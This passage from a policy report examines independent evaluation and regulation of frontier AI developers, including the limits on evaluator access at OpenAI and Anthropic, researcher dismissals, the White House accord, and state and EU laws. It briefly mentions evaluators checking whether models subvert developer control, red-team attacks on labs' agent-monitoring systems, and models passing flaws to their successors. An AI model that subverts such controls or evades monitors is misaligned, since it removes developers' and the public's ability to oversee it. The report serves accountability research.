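OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights and will also publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused.

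However, Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including every new model before its launch. If Transluce found something frightening in one of them, the board committee would hear about it, but customers and regulators wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. There is a reasonable argument for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But an employee with unwelcome information will know that Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm it.

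OpenAI also approves in advance which employees can talk to Apollo's staff. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches them, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

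Access to messages could matter a great deal. Much of the evidence about Uber's self-driving program came from emails and meeting notes, and someone who had only driven the car or read its test results would have missed it.

### Three dismissals in October

On 9 October 2026, about five weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

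The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher can have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still share something the rules don't allow. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether these three did that, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach as harshly if it had involved a supplier. The case is better evidence of the incentives facing remaining employees. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them blames a conversation with an evaluator. A cautious employee might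 now wait for written permission before saying anything to METR.

The approved list could help the people on it by telling them that they may speak, but it makes informal conversation look riskier for everyone else. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable. He was glad that the program existed but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise.

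### Apollo's complaint

Apollo had agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward them for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests did not bring out such behavior.
- The models had not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted this whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). With that access, Apollo could say something about the first claim for one model, but almost nothing about the other three claims.

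*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) describes a memo in which Nightingale argued that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims. It also includes a reply from Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, who called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

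Chen's emphasis on "initial" access is partly fair, because the assessment has two stages and the first is about training. But OpenAI had publicly promised access to selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, for that first stage. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was narrower than what OpenAI had announced for that stage alone. The talks were continuing when the dispute became public, so OpenAI may still widen access.

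Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Without it, Apollo might have published a careful report on part of one training run, and OpenAI could have described its models as independently assessed.

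### What METR could do at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave a METR team what it called employee-like access, and said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

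This arrangement has already produced two reports. One reviews the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the danger that AI will take over AI research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the February version and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed by then.

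METR published this warning on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. That was too late to affect what the company did with those models over the summer, though the warning can still improve the next report.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

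The redactions do more harm because the evidence didn't point clearly one way, which makes METR's summary harder to accept on its own. Another expert might have disagreed after seeing the same material, but no outside expert can now check it. Anthropic still had a good reason for the redactions, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would worsen the danger that METR was studying.

Anthropic seems to have given METR broader access than OpenAI has given Apollo, and the results came sooner. But both companies chose their evaluators and keep the right to redact. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators' findings carry little weight in decisions. Neither company has said publicly that a bad finding would delay a launch.

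### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns Grok's developer) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor to assess it, and send the reports to a committee of independent directors.

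The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until early December, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and a company that misses any of the deadlines faces no penalty.

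The order of the deadlines is odd, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will presumably check. The board meeting is due on the same day as the standards, so there may be very little compliance to review at first.

A deadline for oversight can also rush the work. The White House gave the companies four weeks, over a holiday, to hire an auditor, and only a few groups have experience with such audits. A company running late could hire whoever is free, agree to a narrow assignment and announce on 31 December that it has kept its promise. Even drug regulators, who have much more practice, seem to do worse work in the December rush.

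The dates still have some use, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. But a company needs only a signed contract to name an auditor, and the accord doesn't require the auditor to report before any particular model launches.

The federal government can be much more forceful. In June 2026 it imposed what Caffier (2026), in *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted*, calls a "de facto ban" on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Critics, including Anthropic employees, called it unreasonable and aimed at one company. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2. The episode shows that the government can obstruct a release, but it is poor evidence that this power makes releases safer. That depends on whether officials had found a real danger and would have treated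 a competitor's model the same way.

### Laws on disclosure and audits

Three American states and the European Union have written some of these checks into law.

| Law | When it applies | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, publish a report by the launch of each new frontier model, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
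| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar requirements, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and under the code give regulators a report by launch |

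California's law comes closest to this report's main concern because it regulates both the timing of safety documents and their truth. It requires a report at or before launch and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. If launching a week early brings in more than the fine, the fine alone won't make the company wait until its report is ready.

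The attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53, although the Midas Project has accused both OpenAI and SpaceXAI of violating it. The complaint about Grok 4.5's late card should be easier to resolve because it depends on two dates, while the one about OpenAI depends on how the company's safety framework is interpreted.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks, but only when they report to certain people, including the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Independent evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so an employee who takes a serious concern to an evaluator working in the same office has less clear protection than one who takes it to the attorney general.

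Another weakness is that a model counts as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. A company that learns to get the same abilities from less computing could build an equally dangerous model that falls below this threshold.

New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, which raises the same doubt as California's penalties. Under its 72-hour rule, officials would learn of an accident sooner, but still only after the release.

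Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as record-keeping and the independence of the people who approve releases. It is badly timed for judging any one model, because a company that launches every two months would release six models between audits.

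None of the three state laws requires a developer to get approval before a release. The European system comes closer. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but signing is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they launch a model, although in some circumstances they can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

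The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to matter in a launch decision. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, and no fine or recall under them is publicly known. The reports go to officials, so the public may not find out even if the Commission has persuaded a company to change something.

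### A wait before the next model

In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His wider plan for legislation also includes outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Anthropic's voluntary trial is much shorter, at two weeks.

The purpose is to give people time to learn what a model is like before it helps train its successor. A model with a bad habit could pass it on by writing training code or grading answers for the next one. Under the simple statistical model used earlier, in which testers take an average of 60 days to find a given flaw, they would have a 21% chance of finding it within two weeks, 63% within 60 days and 78% within 90.

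The wait would set research back by less than its full length, because staff could keep using the previous model. A 75-day wait would put the company about 17 days behind if the new model made research 30% faster, and 50 days behind if it made research three times as fast. The rule would delay research most when the jump in ability was largest, which is when a wait seems most useful.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies would benefit from rules they had designed. The objection has some force, because a developer with several models on sale can put up with a 90-day wait more easily than a start-up can. But the wait would apply to much stronger models, and the companies building those are mostly the leading ones.

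Lifland's objection, that Amodei's measures would slow development far too little, goes the other way.

A fixed waiting period also has practical problems. Someone has to decide when a model counts as much stronger, and a developer could avoid the rule by taking several smaller steps. Outsiders can't see how a company uses a model internally unless they have someone inside. The period also ends whether or not the testers have finished, so everyone could come to expect to proceed at that point. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has proposed limits tied to human capabilities instead. These would avoid an arbitrary number of days, but people would have to agree on how to measure the capabilities.

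Amodei seems to recognize the last problem with a timer. In an essay that CyberScoop quoted, he wrote that control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He suggested that a federal center for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted. An official with that power could extend a wait after a bad result, which a timer can't do.

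### Which checks have changed something?

Ordinary testing before launch had the clearest effect on a release. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it dealt with them. OpenAI also changed its gpt-oss tests after outside reviews. In both cases OpenAI could have ignored the advice, but the outsiders had found something specific that its staff could fix.

Short visits inside companies have produced similar findings. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Engineers can fix a vulnerability like that within days, but they can't act on a general judgment that risk is low.

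Embedded evaluation has so far been shown to affect safety claims only at Anthropic, where METR's review made public a qualification that the company's own report lacked. No outside evaluator has been publicly credited with delaying a launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic presented their 2026 delays as their own decisions.

California's law may have made companies publish model cards sooner. The Grok 4 card, which came out before the law took effect, was delayed much longer than the Grok 4.5 card. But criticism of the first delay could explain the improvement equally well.

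| Check | Who can stop a release | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before launch | The developer | Fixes to safeguards before release |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The developer | A public disagreement about a risk threshold |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | The developer, including its board committee | Too new to judge |
| White House accord | The developer | Too new to judge |
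| California's SB 53 | Nobody under the law's reporting rules | Possibly faster publication |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Nobody under their reporting and audit rules | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | No publicly known order or fine |
| Amodei's proposed wait | A government body, if Congress creates the power | Not law |
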